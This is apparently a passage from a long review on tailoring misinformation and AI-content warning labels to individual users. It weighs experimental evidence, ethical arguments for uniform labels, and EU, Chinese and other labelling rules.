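Tailoring warning labels to users gains nothing over a uniform label if the same label is best for everybody, however much its effect varies between users. Suppose trusting and sceptical users are equally numerous. Label P raises discernment by 20 points among trusting users and 2 among sceptical ones, while label Q raises it by 6 and 1. P helps trusting users ten times as much as sceptical ones, but it is the better label for both groups. Choosing the best label for each user therefore means showing everyone P, so the average increase is 11 points with or without tailoring.

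The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the platform knows every effect exactly. A tailored policy based on wrong estimates can do worse than a uniform label. If the platform in the earlier example mixed up its Skeptics and Believers, discernment would rise by only 4 points on average, 3 fewer than with the best single label.

Researchers can also find a gain from tailoring that doesn't exist. Suppose two labels work equally well for everybody, and an experiment estimates the difference between them in ten groups of users, with a standard error of 3 points in each. By chance, each label will look better in some groups. If the researchers pick the apparent winner in each group and calculate the gain from the same data, they will find a gain of about 0.8 points on average, even though the true gain is zero. To avoid this, they need to choose each group's label using one set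 of people and test those choices on another.

### Nudges and tips in Kenya and Nigeria

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) tested tailoring in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*. Starting in February 2021, they recruited adults through Facebook advertisements and paid them about 50 cents in phone credit to talk to a chatbot on Messenger. Each participant saw four posts about preventing or treating COVID-19, two true and two false, and said whether they would share each one publicly on their timeline or privately through Messenger. Participants then answered some questions about media use, received a randomly assigned intervention or none, and judged four new posts.

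The learning stage used 4,761 participants to find promising interventions. Each participant was given one of seven messages, such as tips or a training video, or no message. The posts they saw had one of four kinds of label or added information, or none, which made 40 combinations in all. An algorithm updated its estimates after each batch of participants and assigned people more often to combinations that had worked for others like them, whereas Ofcom's algorithm ignored participants' characteristics. The researchers estimated that, during this stage, tailoring the assignments reduced false sharing by about 1% compared with assigning everyone at random, a difference that could easily be chance.

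The researchers then tested the best candidates on 10,531 new people. One was an accuracy nudge, which asked participants whether an unrelated post was accurate before they saw the other posts. Another was Facebook's list of ten tips for spotting false news. On the false posts, some participants saw a fact-check label and others saw related articles from reliable sources. For another group, an assignment policy chose among the nudge, the tips, a video, and advice on suppressing emotion.

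The researchers later estimated the effect of a simpler policy that chose only between the nudge and the tips. The table shows how each intervention changed the proportion of posts that people intended to share by either route. Without an intervention, they intended to share 46.6% of the false posts and 67.9% of the true ones.

| Intervention | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check label | −0.6 points (not significant) | +0.1 |
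| Related articles | +0.8 (not significant) | −1.0 |
| Accuracy nudge for everyone | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Facebook's tips for everyone | −2.0 (not significant) | +0.5 |
| Policy with four messages | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Policy with two messages | −3.3 | +0.5 |

None of the changes for true posts was significant. The four-message policy did no better than giving everyone the nudge. The two-message policy reduced sharing of false posts by 1.0 point more than the nudge, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points (p = .011). The difference is small in absolute terms, but it makes the intervention over 40% more effective than the nudge.

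The improvement came from a minority of people who did better with tips. The next table shows the proportion of false posts that people would share after each message, grouped by the message the two-message policy would have chosen for them.

| Policy's choice | After the nudge | After the tips |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge (79% of people) | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| Tips (21% of people) | 55.5% | 49.0% |

The better intervention differed between the two groups, which is what tailoring requires. The tips were 6.5 points better for the smaller group, while the nudge was 2.1 points better for the larger one, although the second difference was not quite significant (p = .071). People in the smaller group were less digitally literate, slightly older, more often women and more likely to support the governing party. A reminder to think about accuracy may do little for someone who doesn't know what to look for,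 whereas a list of warning signs could help. The nudge may be enough for people who already have the skills. A platform often knows a user's age and gender, but it would have to ask about digital literacy or infer it.

Having more messages to choose from probably made the four-message policy less effective. For each kind of user, the policy picks the message with the highest estimated effect. With more messages, the highest estimate is more likely to be high by chance, and each estimate is based on fewer people. The four-message policy assigned just over 1% of people to the video or the advice on emotions, but the two policies also differed in whom they assigned to the nudge and whom to the tips. They chose the same message for only 74% of participants.

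The number of messages was not the only difference, though. The researchers built the four-message policy to improve sharing discernment, which they calculated as

*Y* = −*M* + 0.5*T*

where *M* is the number of times a participant agreed to share a false post and *T* is the number for true posts. They built the two-message policy to reduce false sharing alone. Users differed mostly in how the messages affected false sharing, so including true posts may have added more noise than information. The experiment can't separate this advantage from the benefit of having fewer messages.

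The two-message result is also less secure than the others because the researchers had not preregistered it, meaning they had not committed to the analysis before collecting the data. They also did not assign anyone to the two-message policy, but estimated its effect from participants who had, by chance, received the message they would have got under it. Someone who had a one-in-five chance of getting the tips and got them counts as about five similar people, and a statistical model of everyone's answers makes the estimate more precise. The method is sound because the researchers knew each person's chances of getting each message. Still, a new experiment should assign people to the two-message policy and compare them directly with people who all get the nudge.

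Such an experiment would have to be large. With about 10,500 participants, the standard error of the gain was 0.4 points, so the same design would need around 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a point. A study of that size would be expensive for a university but not for a large social network.

Offer-Westort and colleagues tailored messages that people saw before the posts, not labels on the posts, so their experiment provides some evidence for tailoring a short lesson but none for tailoring a warning label. The warning label they tested, a fact-check label, had no detectable effect on sharing, and the estimate rules out a reduction of more than about 2.8 points. The reductions in Martel and Rand's American experiments were much larger. Some participants in Kenya and Nigeria may have wanted to share a labelled post to pass on the fact-check.

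### A patriotic warning for climate sceptics

In *Stop the Spread*, Cozac, Mende and colleagues (2025) tailored a warning label using research on moral foundations, the basic values people use to judge right and wrong. According to this research, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give at least as much weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Because people who doubt climate change are more often conservative, Cozac and colleagues expected a warning that appealed to those three values to work better on them than a standard one.

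In one test, 1,191 people saw a social media post about an invented petition in which more than 31,000 scientists rejected the consensus on human-caused climate change. Some saw no warning, and others saw a standard warning with a red stop sign. The rest saw a stop sign decorated like an American flag, with text asking them to "be loyal to our leaders" and describing the spread of misinformation as a betrayal. The table shows how willing people were to like, comment on or share the post. Sceptics are people whose doubts about climate change were one standard deviation above average, and non-sceptics are those one standard deviation below.

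| | No warning | Standard warning | Values-based warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 4.22 | 3.39 | 3.31 |
| Non-sceptics | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.40 |

Both warnings clearly reduced engagement among sceptics, but the difference between them was tiny and not significant (p = .67). For sharing to promote the post, the standard warning did slightly better among sceptics (3.09 against 3.23), but this difference was not significant either.

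The small differences in the table wouldn't support tailoring even if they were real. The values-based warning had the lower score in both groups, so the best policy would be to show everyone the flag, including the people it was not designed for. The case for tailoring depends on whether the difference between the two warnings changes with scepticism, and the study found no sign that it does (p = .99).

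The experiment could still have missed a moderate advantage for the values-based warning. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.37 points for the difference between the two warnings among sceptics, so the values-based warning could be up to 0.45 points better or up to 0.29 points worse. An advantage of 0.45 points would be about half of the standard warning's effect.

The values-based warning beat no warning, but so did the standard one, and Cozac and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that their hypothesis failed. They add that generic warnings may be a reliable choice where tailoring is not feasible. In the abstract, however, they write that warning labels work best when they fit people's existing beliefs, values and self-image, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

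Their other experiments support a uniform label more than a tailored one. In one, 937 people saw a post that exaggerated climate change, claiming that Miami and New York would be under water within 18 months. The standard warning reduced engagement among liberals but not among strong conservatives, who were unlikely to engage with the post anyway. In another, 971 people saw the petition against the climate consensus, and the same warning reduced engagement among conservatives but not among strong liberals. In both experiments, the warning reduced engagement among the people the post was most likely to attract, although the researchers assigned the warning at random.

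A further experiment tested a warning on a deepfake video in which a politician promoted essential oils as a cancer treatment. Among 1,319 people, the warning reduced engagement from 3.06 to 2.20 for women and from 2.82 to 2.33 for men. Cozac and colleagues treat this as a reason to consider gender when designing warnings. But the difference between the sexes was only marginally significant (p = .098), and the warning reduced engagement for both, so tailoring by gender gains nothing if the choice is only whether to show this warning.

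### Why matching works better for opinions than for accuracy

The flag warning draws on research on persuasion, where matching a message to its audience has often worked. Stagnaro, Pink and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans' belief in false news*, cite experiments in which appeals to loyalty, authority or purity increased conservatives' support for environmental protection, same-sex marriage and immigration. They tried the same approach on belief in news.

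In one experiment, 2,009 conservative Republicans read either an essay called "Truth, an American Value" or one about the history of neckties. The essay on truth quoted the Bible and presented it as patriotic to accept inconvenient facts and reject convenient falsehoods. Everyone then rated the accuracy of 20 political headlines, half of them true.

Readers of the essay on truth said they valued accuracy about 2 points more on a 100-point scale, but they were no better than the other group at telling true headlines from false ones. The result was the same for headlines that favoured Republicans and those that favoured Democrats.

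People who valued accuracy more tended to believe fewer false headlines, so the researchers had reason to hope for an improvement, but they found none. They suggest that the increase in how much people valued accuracy may have been too small to matter, or that participants may only have wanted to appear more careful. Another possibility they raise is that people who value accuracy also put more effort into judging headlines, and that this effort helps them.

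A message about climate policy is meant to change readers' opinions, and an appeal to their values can give them a reason to change. To judge headlines better, readers have to know or notice something about each headline, and a patriotic essay contains no information about whether a particular one is true. This may be why success in persuasion doesn't carry over. Stagnaro and colleagues did not include a generic essay on the importance of accuracy, so their experiment did not test whether matching the message to conservative values made any difference. But the matched essay did not improve discernment at all, so there was no benefit for the matching to increase.

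### Flags from one's own party

Tailoring has looked more promising when the label shows what a person's own political side thinks. In *The Misleading count*, Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024) added a count of users who had tagged a post as misleading next to the usual count of likes. They ran two experiments with 1,708 US Democratic and Republican voters and one with 804 British Labour and Conservative voters. All participants saw invented, inaccurate posts under the names of politicians from the party they had voted for. Half were told that the tags came from supporters of the same party, and half that they came from users in general.

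Across the three experiments, the tag count on a post reduced the number of people likely to share it by about 25% when the tags were attributed to their own party and by 12% when they were attributed to users in general. The difference was significant (p = .014). The two versions of the label differed only in the group that had supposedly done the tagging, so this comparison isolates the effect of that group better than most.

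The source seemed to matter more than the size of the count. In the later American experiment, a count from a participant's own party, equal to 20% of the likes, reduced willingness to share by 0.27 points on the rating scale. A count from users in general, equal to 80% of the likes, reduced it by 0.20. The count also worked for people unusually attached to their party or its leaders, whom fact-checks often fail to influence. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

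In Britain, a count from a person's own party worked no better than a general count. Pretus and colleagues attribute this to weaker political polarisation, but two countries are too few to test that explanation.

The British experiment also included a uniform label, Twitter's official "misleading" tag, which reduced the number of likely sharers by 34%, more than either version of the count did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the tag stated that users could not share the post, so participants had to say whether they would pass it on in some other way, such as by taking a screenshot. Some of the reduction may reflect that extra effort. But a platform that is confident a post is false can block shares for everyone, so it should compare any tailored label with that option too.

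Another limitation is that every post was false. Party supporters might tag true but inconvenient posts as misleading, and their fellow supporters might then stop sharing those as well. The experiments could not detect this, so they show less sharing but not a better ability to tell true posts from false ones. They also rest on the assumption that enough Democrats would flag false posts by Democratic politicians, and that enough Republicans would flag false posts by Republican politicians. If hardly anyone did, each party's supporters would see a count near zero on the posts most likely to mislead them.

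A platform could show everyone the same label with both parties' counts, and each reader would still learn what their own side thought. Pretus and colleagues did not test this version, but it would be a natural alternative to the tailored one.

The most effective warning sometimes comes from a source that doesn't share the reader's politics. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, showed 216 Americans political headlines formatted as Facebook posts. The false ones carried no warning, a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker" or the same warning from a "Red Fact-Checker". Both left-leaning and right- or centre-leaning fact-checkers had actually debunked every false headline, so either source was plausible.

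Warnings from liberal and conservative fact-checkers both reduced belief in the false headlines, and neither backfired. Conservatives responded particularly well to the liberal fact-checker when the false headline favoured liberals, possibly because a source is more credible when it corrects a claim that favours its own side. A platform that matched fact-checkers to readers by party would have shown those conservatives the less effective source.

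The best choice may therefore depend on the politics of both the claim and the reader. If so, a uniform rule could provide some of the benefit by naming a fact-checker from the side that the false claim favours, whoever is reading. Lee and colleagues' study was small. It also didn't include a warning from a neutral fact-checker, so it doesn't show whether either partisan source works better than an ordinary label.

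### Explanations written for one reader

Language models have made it easier to tailor the explanation behind a warning as well as the warning itself. For *MisinfoEval* (2024), Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 explain why a headline was true or false in a way meant to appeal to a reader of a given age, gender, race, education and political leaning. They tested the explanations on American crowdworkers in a simulated news feed.

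The researchers called an explanation aligned with its reader if at least two of the five attributes were right. On a four-point helpfulness scale, readers rated aligned explanations 2.90 on average, generic ones 2.71 and misaligned ones 2.61, so a poor match was worse than no personalisation. About half of the personalised explanations were aligned, so personalised explanations averaged around 2.75 overall, hardly better than the generic version. A platform would need to know its users considerably better to gain much from personalisation.

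In a separate test with 157 people, those who saw aligned explanations judged 85.9% of the headlines correctly, compared with 76.7% in the other group. How strongly this supports personalisation depends on what the other group saw, which isn't clear. Gabriel and colleagues call the other group's explanations "nonpersonalized" in one place but misaligned elsewhere. Their analysis relates accuracy to the number of matching attributes, which suggests that the explanations were misaligned. If so, the test shows that well-matched explanations work better than badly matched ones, but it doesn't show that they work better than good generic ones.

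In an earlier phase of the same project, people who opened GPT-4's generic explanations judged 93.9% of the headlines correctly, up from 52.2% before. A bare label stating whether the claim was true raised accuracy from 55.0% to 79.3%. The two phases differed in their participants and procedures, so these results don't show that generic explanations are better than personalised ones. But they suggest that most of the benefit comes from having an explanation at all, rather than from personalising it.

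The personalised texts also contained assumptions about their readers. An explanation for a young, uneducated, white, conservative man addressed him as "mate". GPT-4 produced text that was much more formal and harder to read when told that the reader was educated, and less formal text when told that the reader was Black. Changing the reader from conservative to liberal made almost no difference to length, readability or formality. Readers who recognised these assumptions might find them insulting.

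Tailoring also gives fact-checkers more explanations to review. GPT-4 was given the correct verdict every time, but about 24% of its explanations supported it with faulty reasoning. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a fact-checker who can review one explanation before publication may not be able to review a version for every kind of reader.

### Preferences and simulated readers

In *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), Wen, Lee and colleagues limit the risk of error by starting from an existing explanation. Their system rewrites it for a particular reader but has to keep the verdict, the facts and any qualifications. The new version can be brief or detailed, lead with the evidence or the reasoning, or use plainer language.

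The researchers trained the system on the preferences of simulated readers. They gave a language model a reader's profile, with details such as age, education, news habits and enjoyment of careful thought, and asked it to pick the explanation that person would prefer. When they showed the same explanations in another order, the model repeated its original choice only 59% of the time. They therefore presented the explanations in four orders and kept a choice only if the model made it at least three times.

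They also tested whether the rewrites suited their intended readers or were just better written. Simulated readers compared the version for their own profile with one for a randomly chosen other profile. This is a good control, because a generally better style would have helped both versions. The readers had no consistent preference in about a third of the comparisons. In the rest, they chose their own version about 75% of the time.

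The explanations that readers preferred were not always accurate. With three language models as judges, simulated readers preferred Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites to the originals in 83% to 86% of comparisons, but only 83% of those rewrites passed the check for factual accuracy, compared with 96% for Wen and colleagues' own system. In a separate analysis, further training that system on simulated preferences increased the share of its rewrites that readers preferred from 83% to 90%, while the share that passed the check fell from 95% to 93%. This small loss would matter to a fact-checking service that published thousands of versions.

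Wen and colleagues did not test the explanations on human readers or measure whether anyone judged claims more accurately. Their results show that a system can fit explanations to a profile, but not that real people with that profile would prefer those explanations or learn more from them.

*Using Personalisation to Tackle Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Media*, Barman's 2025 doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, proposes a framework that chooses interventions for people based on their characteristics and behaviour. In two experiments with real users, responses to interventions differed significantly according to those characteristics. Barman then tested the complete framework in simulation rather than with real users, and found it more effective than a baseline system.

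The experiments support the premise that users differ, but a difference in response doesn't by itself mean that tailoring improves on the best uniform intervention. The simulation can't settle the matter either, because its result depends on assumptions about how each kind of user would respond. If the assumption is that different users do best with different interventions, a system that matches them will come out ahead. Only an experiment that assigns real people to the framework or to the best uniform intervention could test that assumption. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* is similarly cautious, and the 2025 paper calls personalised correction "a promising yet complex approach" that needs much more research.

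Even real people's preferences would not reliably show which explanations improve their judgement. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) compared explanations based on a post's content, explanations based on its social context, and combinations of the two. People became better at detecting misinformation when the two parts of a combined explanation agreed. When the parts conflicted, people found the combination more useful than either part alone, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suspected that people were picking out whichever part supported their existing view, but found no strong evidence for this.

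The gain formula works for any outcome, so tailoring can increase satisfaction while reducing discernment. Suppose a short explanation raises everyone's discernment by 6 points and a long one raises it by 10, but half of the users prefer the short one. Giving each user their preferred version would earn high ratings but raise discernment by only 8 points on average, compared with 10 if everyone saw the long explanation.

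## Arguments and laws that favour one label for everyone

Experiments have found at best small gains from tailoring labels. Even if the gains were large, a platform could have good reasons to show everyone the same label. Labels also affect how people deal with one another and how much power the platform has over them, and experiments on individual readers don't measure these effects.

Suppose someone posts an AI-made video of the dam above a flooded town breaking, though the dam is intact. Two neighbours, Anna and Ben, both see it. The platform has classed Anna as trusting, so it covers the video with a dismissible panel that reads "False. AI made this video, and the dam has not broken." It has classed Ben as a sceptic who needs little help, so it shows him only the words "AI-generated" in a thin grey line under the video.

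### What the neighbours know about each other

If both neighbours saw the panel, Anna and Ben would each know what the platform had told the other, and each would know that the other knew. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, and it matters when people have to act together. Whether Anna should leave town at once depends partly on whether her neighbours are about to fill the only road out. She can guess their plans better if she knows what warning they saw.

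Showing people different labels can also confuse them when they discuss the same content. If Anna tells Ben that the platform marked a video as false, but he sees only "AI-generated", which is a different claim, he may conclude that she misread the label or that the platform isn't sure.

This argument from publicity assumes that people use labels to work out what others believe, and that a uniform label lets them do so. But even a uniform label is a poor guide to what others believe. Feeds differ, so Ben might never have seen the video. Platforms also often fail to label copies, so he might have seen one without a label.

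A platform could also publish a page for each post that lists every version of the post's label. Anna and Ben could use that page to settle their disagreement. Few people would probably open it, though, since hardly anyone in the study by Forstner and colleagues clicked for an explanation.

The argument is much stronger against showing people different verdicts than against showing them the same verdict in different sizes. Ben needs to know that the platform labelled the video false, and it helps Anna to know that he knows. Neither needs to know how large the text on the other's label is. How often this matters is unknown, because the experiments on tailored warnings tested readers one at a time.

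### Checking a label from outside

An outsider can check a uniform label with a single account. When Rijsbosch and colleagues audited AI labels, they could count the labels on ordinary posts without checking whether other users saw different ones.

With tailored labels, an account shows only the label the platform chooses for it. If the wording, named source, level of detail, prominence and timing each have two versions, a post has 32 possible labels. Suppose researchers suspect that the platform shows the strong panel to 70% of younger users but only 60% of older ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 360 accounts in each age group, each with a realistic history of clicks and shares. If the indicator is adaptive, the difference might change within weeks.

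Ben is in a worse position than the researchers, because nothing on his screen shows that a stronger warning exists. He would find out only by comparing his phone with Anna's.

The best reply is that a platform can record every label it shows and let auditors run its assignment policy on all its users. Auditors would then learn more than anyone could from test accounts. This works well for a simple rule, such as larger text for people over 70, but less well for a system that learns from behaviour, because auditors who can see what it did might still struggle to explain why. Auditing also replaces a check that any journalist can make with one that needs the company's cooperation.

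### A record of who believes things

Tailoring labels by disposition requires estimating how readily each user believes what they read. The privacy argument for a uniform label is that it doesn't need these estimates, which are sensitive and which companies can lose or misuse. A list of very trusting people, for example, would be valuable to a fraudster.

Defenders of tailoring can reply that one more score adds little because platforms already predict what users will click on, but a score for how readily users believe what they see can be exploited more widely. Knowing that Anna believes most of what she sees helps someone sell her anything, whereas knowing that she likes gardening videos mainly helps someone sell her gardening tools.

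The label can also reveal a user's score. If people know that trusting users get the panel and sceptics get the grey line, anyone who looks over Anna's shoulder or sees a screenshot she posts learns how the platform has classed her. Better data security can't prevent this, because the label has to be visible to work.

### Equal labels and equal protection

The argument from equality is that Ben shouldn't get a weaker warning than his neighbour because of a guess about his character, and platforms often guess wrongly. If he believes the video, he can object that the platform knew it was false and told Anna but not him.

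However, the same label doesn't protect everyone equally. In Martel and Rand's experiments, fact-checkers' warnings had only about half their usual effect on belief among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most. If another label would help those people more, a platform that uses one label for everyone protects them less than it could.

Both sides could accept testing whether tailoring leaves anyone worse off than the best uniform label would. In the earlier example with labels X and Y, perfect tailoring left nobody worse off than showing everyone X. When one user in five was placed in the wrong group, the average gain was still higher than with X alone, but the misplaced Believers gained only 6 points of discernment instead of 12 and had no way of knowing this.

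A platform could avoid this by showing everyone the full standard warning and using tailoring only to add to it. Ben would see the same panel as everyone else, and people who needed more help would get something extra. However, the platform could no longer spare people interruptions they don't need.

The losses might also fall unevenly. In the study in Kenya and Nigeria, the people the two-message policy chose tips for were slightly older than the rest and more often women. This isn't a problem if the tips help them, but a platform that sent weaker warnings to a group like this would need a much better justification.

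### An algorithm with two goals

A company that chooses labels person by person can influence some people's beliefs without others noticing. This is the argument from manipulation, and it applies even if no one intends harm.

Suppose an algorithm scores each label by taking the percentage points of false belief it prevents and subtracting the percentage by which it reduces viewing time. The panel prevents 12 points of false belief for both neighbours. It reduces Anna's viewing time by 2% but Ben's by 10%, because interruptions make him close the app. The grey line prevents 4 points and reduces viewing time by 1% for each of them.

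| | Score of the panel | Score of the grey line | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 3 | Panel |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | Grey line |
| One label for both (average) | 6 | 3 | Panel |

Ben would benefit from the panel as much as Anna, but he gets the grey line because warning him costs the company more. If the company had to show both neighbours the same label, he would get the panel.

A uniform label is only a partial defence. If the company gave lost viewing time more than 1.6 times as much weight, it would choose the grey line for both neighbours. Everyone would then get a weak warning, though at least journalists and regulators would see it too. The company also has a more powerful tool, since it decides whether Ben sees the video at all. The feed is probably the bigger concern for anyone worried about platforms steering beliefs, but that is no reason to give platforms another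 way to steer them.

Helpful wording is also hard to distinguish from manipulation. El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, asked 16 researchers, designers and engineers to write questions about a draft of the EU's labelling rule. The 149 questions they kept included "What is considered manipulation?" and "What freedom shall the provider have in formulating/offering information to the recipient?" A platform could partly address this problem by promising not to consider engagement when it chooses labels, but outsiders would need access to its systems to check that it kept the promise.

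### One verdict in several forms

The main compromise is to give everyone the same verdict and vary only its presentation. Anna and Ben would both read "False. AI made this video, and the dam has not broken", but Anna would see it on a panel and Ben on a line below the video. Fact-checkers would have one verdict to defend, and the platform could not call the video false for one party's supporters and doubtful for the other's.

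But a verdict doesn't help Ben if he doesn't notice it, so the compromise must set a minimum prominence for the label. A platform could test each version on the people it is meant for and ask them what the label said. If 90% of trusting users could report the verdict but only 50% of sceptics could, the platform would not really be giving both groups the same verdict.

The compromise does not improve privacy, because the platform must still estimate each user's disposition to decide who sees the panel. Other replies concern who controls that estimate.

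Ben might consent to profiling in return for fewer interruptions. His consent would address part of the privacy objection, provided the company told him what it was optimizing for. It would not help Anna, who still would not know what he had seen.

If users chose their own labels, the platform would not need to estimate which label suits each person, and it could not reserve weak warnings for its most profitable users. Users would also have little reason to complain of unequal treatment. But people who would benefit from warnings may turn them off. Many users also never change their settings, so they would all see the same default label.

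The last option is to keep the profile on Ben's phone. The platform would send every version of the label to every phone, and software on the phone would choose one. The platform would not need to receive his score, but it would have no record of which users saw which label. Phones could report anonymous totals, but those would not reveal whether older people, for example, got weaker warnings than younger ones.

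The table shows how far each reply answers the five objections.

| | Publicity | Audit | Privacy | Equality | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verdict with minimum prominence | Mostly | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Consent to profiling | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| User's own choice | No | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Profile kept on the device | No | Makes it harder | Mostly | No | No |

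The fixed verdict and user choice complement each other. The platform could set the verdict and a minimum label size, and let users choose anything above that minimum. The main remaining problem would be that some people choose badly.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

EU law limits how faint a label can be, though it does not require identical labels. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, must put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers, who use AI systems for anything other than personal purposes, must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

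The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August got until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The amendment did not delay the duty to label deepfakes visibly.

Whether anyone has to label the dam video depends on who made it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that made it for an advertisement would be a deployer and would have to label it. A private person who made it for purely personal reasons would not, even if they posted it on social media. A platform that only distributes the video is not a deployer either, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve existing labels. The Act therefore leaves many of a social network's decisions about labels to other laws.

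Where the duty does apply, the disclosure must be "clear and distinguishable" and must appear no later than when a person first encounters the content. The European Commission interprets this as a duty towards each person exposed. A label that people can easily overlook under normal conditions does not count. A deployer that showed Anna the panel and Ben an easily missed grey line would meet its duty to Anna but probably not to Ben. It could show Ben a smaller label than Anna's, as long as he was likely to notice and understand it.

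The Commission also tells deployers that a video can count as a deepfake even if it would fool only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people, so they should not judge it by its effect on an average person. This is a reason to design labels for the people who are easiest to fool, whether with one strong label or several tailored ones.

Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

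### A common icon

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories who deploy AI must use an icon or label whose main element is the letters "AI", and people must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking. The Commission also offers a free, optional EU icon in three variants.

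The Code calls for "a minimum level of uniformity and consistency". Size, colour and typography may vary as long as the label stays readable and recognisable. The Code also encourages signatories to add a second layer, which can show whether AI generated or modified the item and what it changed. A company could tailor its labels most easily by showing everyone the same two letters and opening the second layer automatically for some people.

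People can also learn a common icon once, like a road sign, and then recognise it everywhere, an advantage that short experiments can't measure. Consistency matters because people can easily misunderstand the label. The Code states that the label isn't meant to inform people about trustworthiness, but many participants in the study by Forstner and colleagues thought a provenance label did. Frequent changes to the icon would probably make such mistakes harder to correct.

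The European Commission (2026) named 266 signatories to the Code in a list updated on 18 November. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the part for providers, but no large social network appeared on the list for deployers. Whether the icon appears in people's feeds will therefore depend largely on the people and companies who upload content. The Code encourages platforms to offer a suitable label in their upload tools.

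### Rules for platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies directly to platforms and requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Article 35 lists measures they could take, including putting "prominent markings" on realistic fake images, audio and video, but it doesn't oblige them to mark every fake. The measure covers fakes made by anyone with any tool, so it could apply to the dam video even if a private person made it with ordinary editing software. A grey line would be a poor example of a prominent marking.

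Independent auditors must check each year whether these large platforms comply with the DSA. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are also the starting point for supervising AI systems built into such platforms. If a platform used AI to choose a label for each user, regulators could use those assessments and audits to ask how it worked.

Article 25 of the DSA prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It can apply to trust indicators, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark looked like a sign of verified identity but was available to anyone who paid. A platform that gave Ben a faint warning because strong ones made him close the app would be taking a similar legal risk. Article 25 excludes practices already covered by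 data protection law or the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, so a complaint about the profiling itself would have to rely on those laws.

The DSA also gives users some control over recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria these systems use, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each system that doesn't use profiling. The law's definition of these systems includes any that determine the relative prominence of information. A system that chose the size of each user's warning might arguably fit that definition, although legislators were mainly thinking of feeds and search results. If so, Ben could ask for a label that didn't depend on his profile, which would probably be the standard one.

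### Inferred political opinions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behaviour. Estimating Ben's scepticism from his clicks would be profiling. A platform needs a legal basis for profiling and has to tell users about it. If the platform relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, users can object. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act generally leaves these rules unchanged.

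The GDPR protects data that reveal a person's political opinions, religious beliefs or health more strictly than other personal data. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing such data unless an exception applies. For a platform that wants to tailor labels, the most realistic exception is explicit consent.

The rule also applies when a platform infers these facts instead of asking about them. In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to appear online. It held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the strict protection applied. By the same reasoning, a platform that inferred Ben's politics from the posts he shared would be processing political data.

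Several designs in the studies above would therefore be difficult to use in the EU without explicit consent. They include naming a fact-checker from the reader's own party and appealing to the moral responsibility of people who trust religious leaders.

General scepticism is a less clear case. In the United States, Republicans trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do, so a score based on that trust partly reveals a person's party. If a score in an EU country were as closely linked to politics, a court might treat it as political data. A score based on how well someone judges non-political headlines would be safer.

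The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, though the size of a label would rarely have such an effect. Keeping Ben's score on his phone would reduce the risk of a leak, but the GDPR might still apply to the company, since it would still decide what the software did with his data and why.

### China, India and South Korea

China regulates the appearance of labels in more detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) and three other agencies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, and implicit labels in a file's metadata. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, published by OCPL, traces this two-part system to rules that took effect in January 2023.

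A service that generates content must put a prominent notice in a video's opening frame and near the player, the state broadcaster CCTV reported. The service may add others in the middle and at the end. A mandatory national standard specifies the labelling method, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it into English. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the height of the label text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side.

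Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Chinese measures also bind platforms that distribute other people's content. Platforms must check uploads and tag them as "AI-generated", "possibly AI-generated" or "suspected AI-generated", according to China Economic Review's *China enforces AI content labelling rules*. The tag depends on the evidence about the content and is the same for every viewer.

A platform could probably give some users a larger label or a longer explanation, but it has little room to give others less. The measures prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label. The one exception to the visible label allows a company that runs an AI generator to supply a copy without one if the user asks for it, the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the company keeps records for at least six months.

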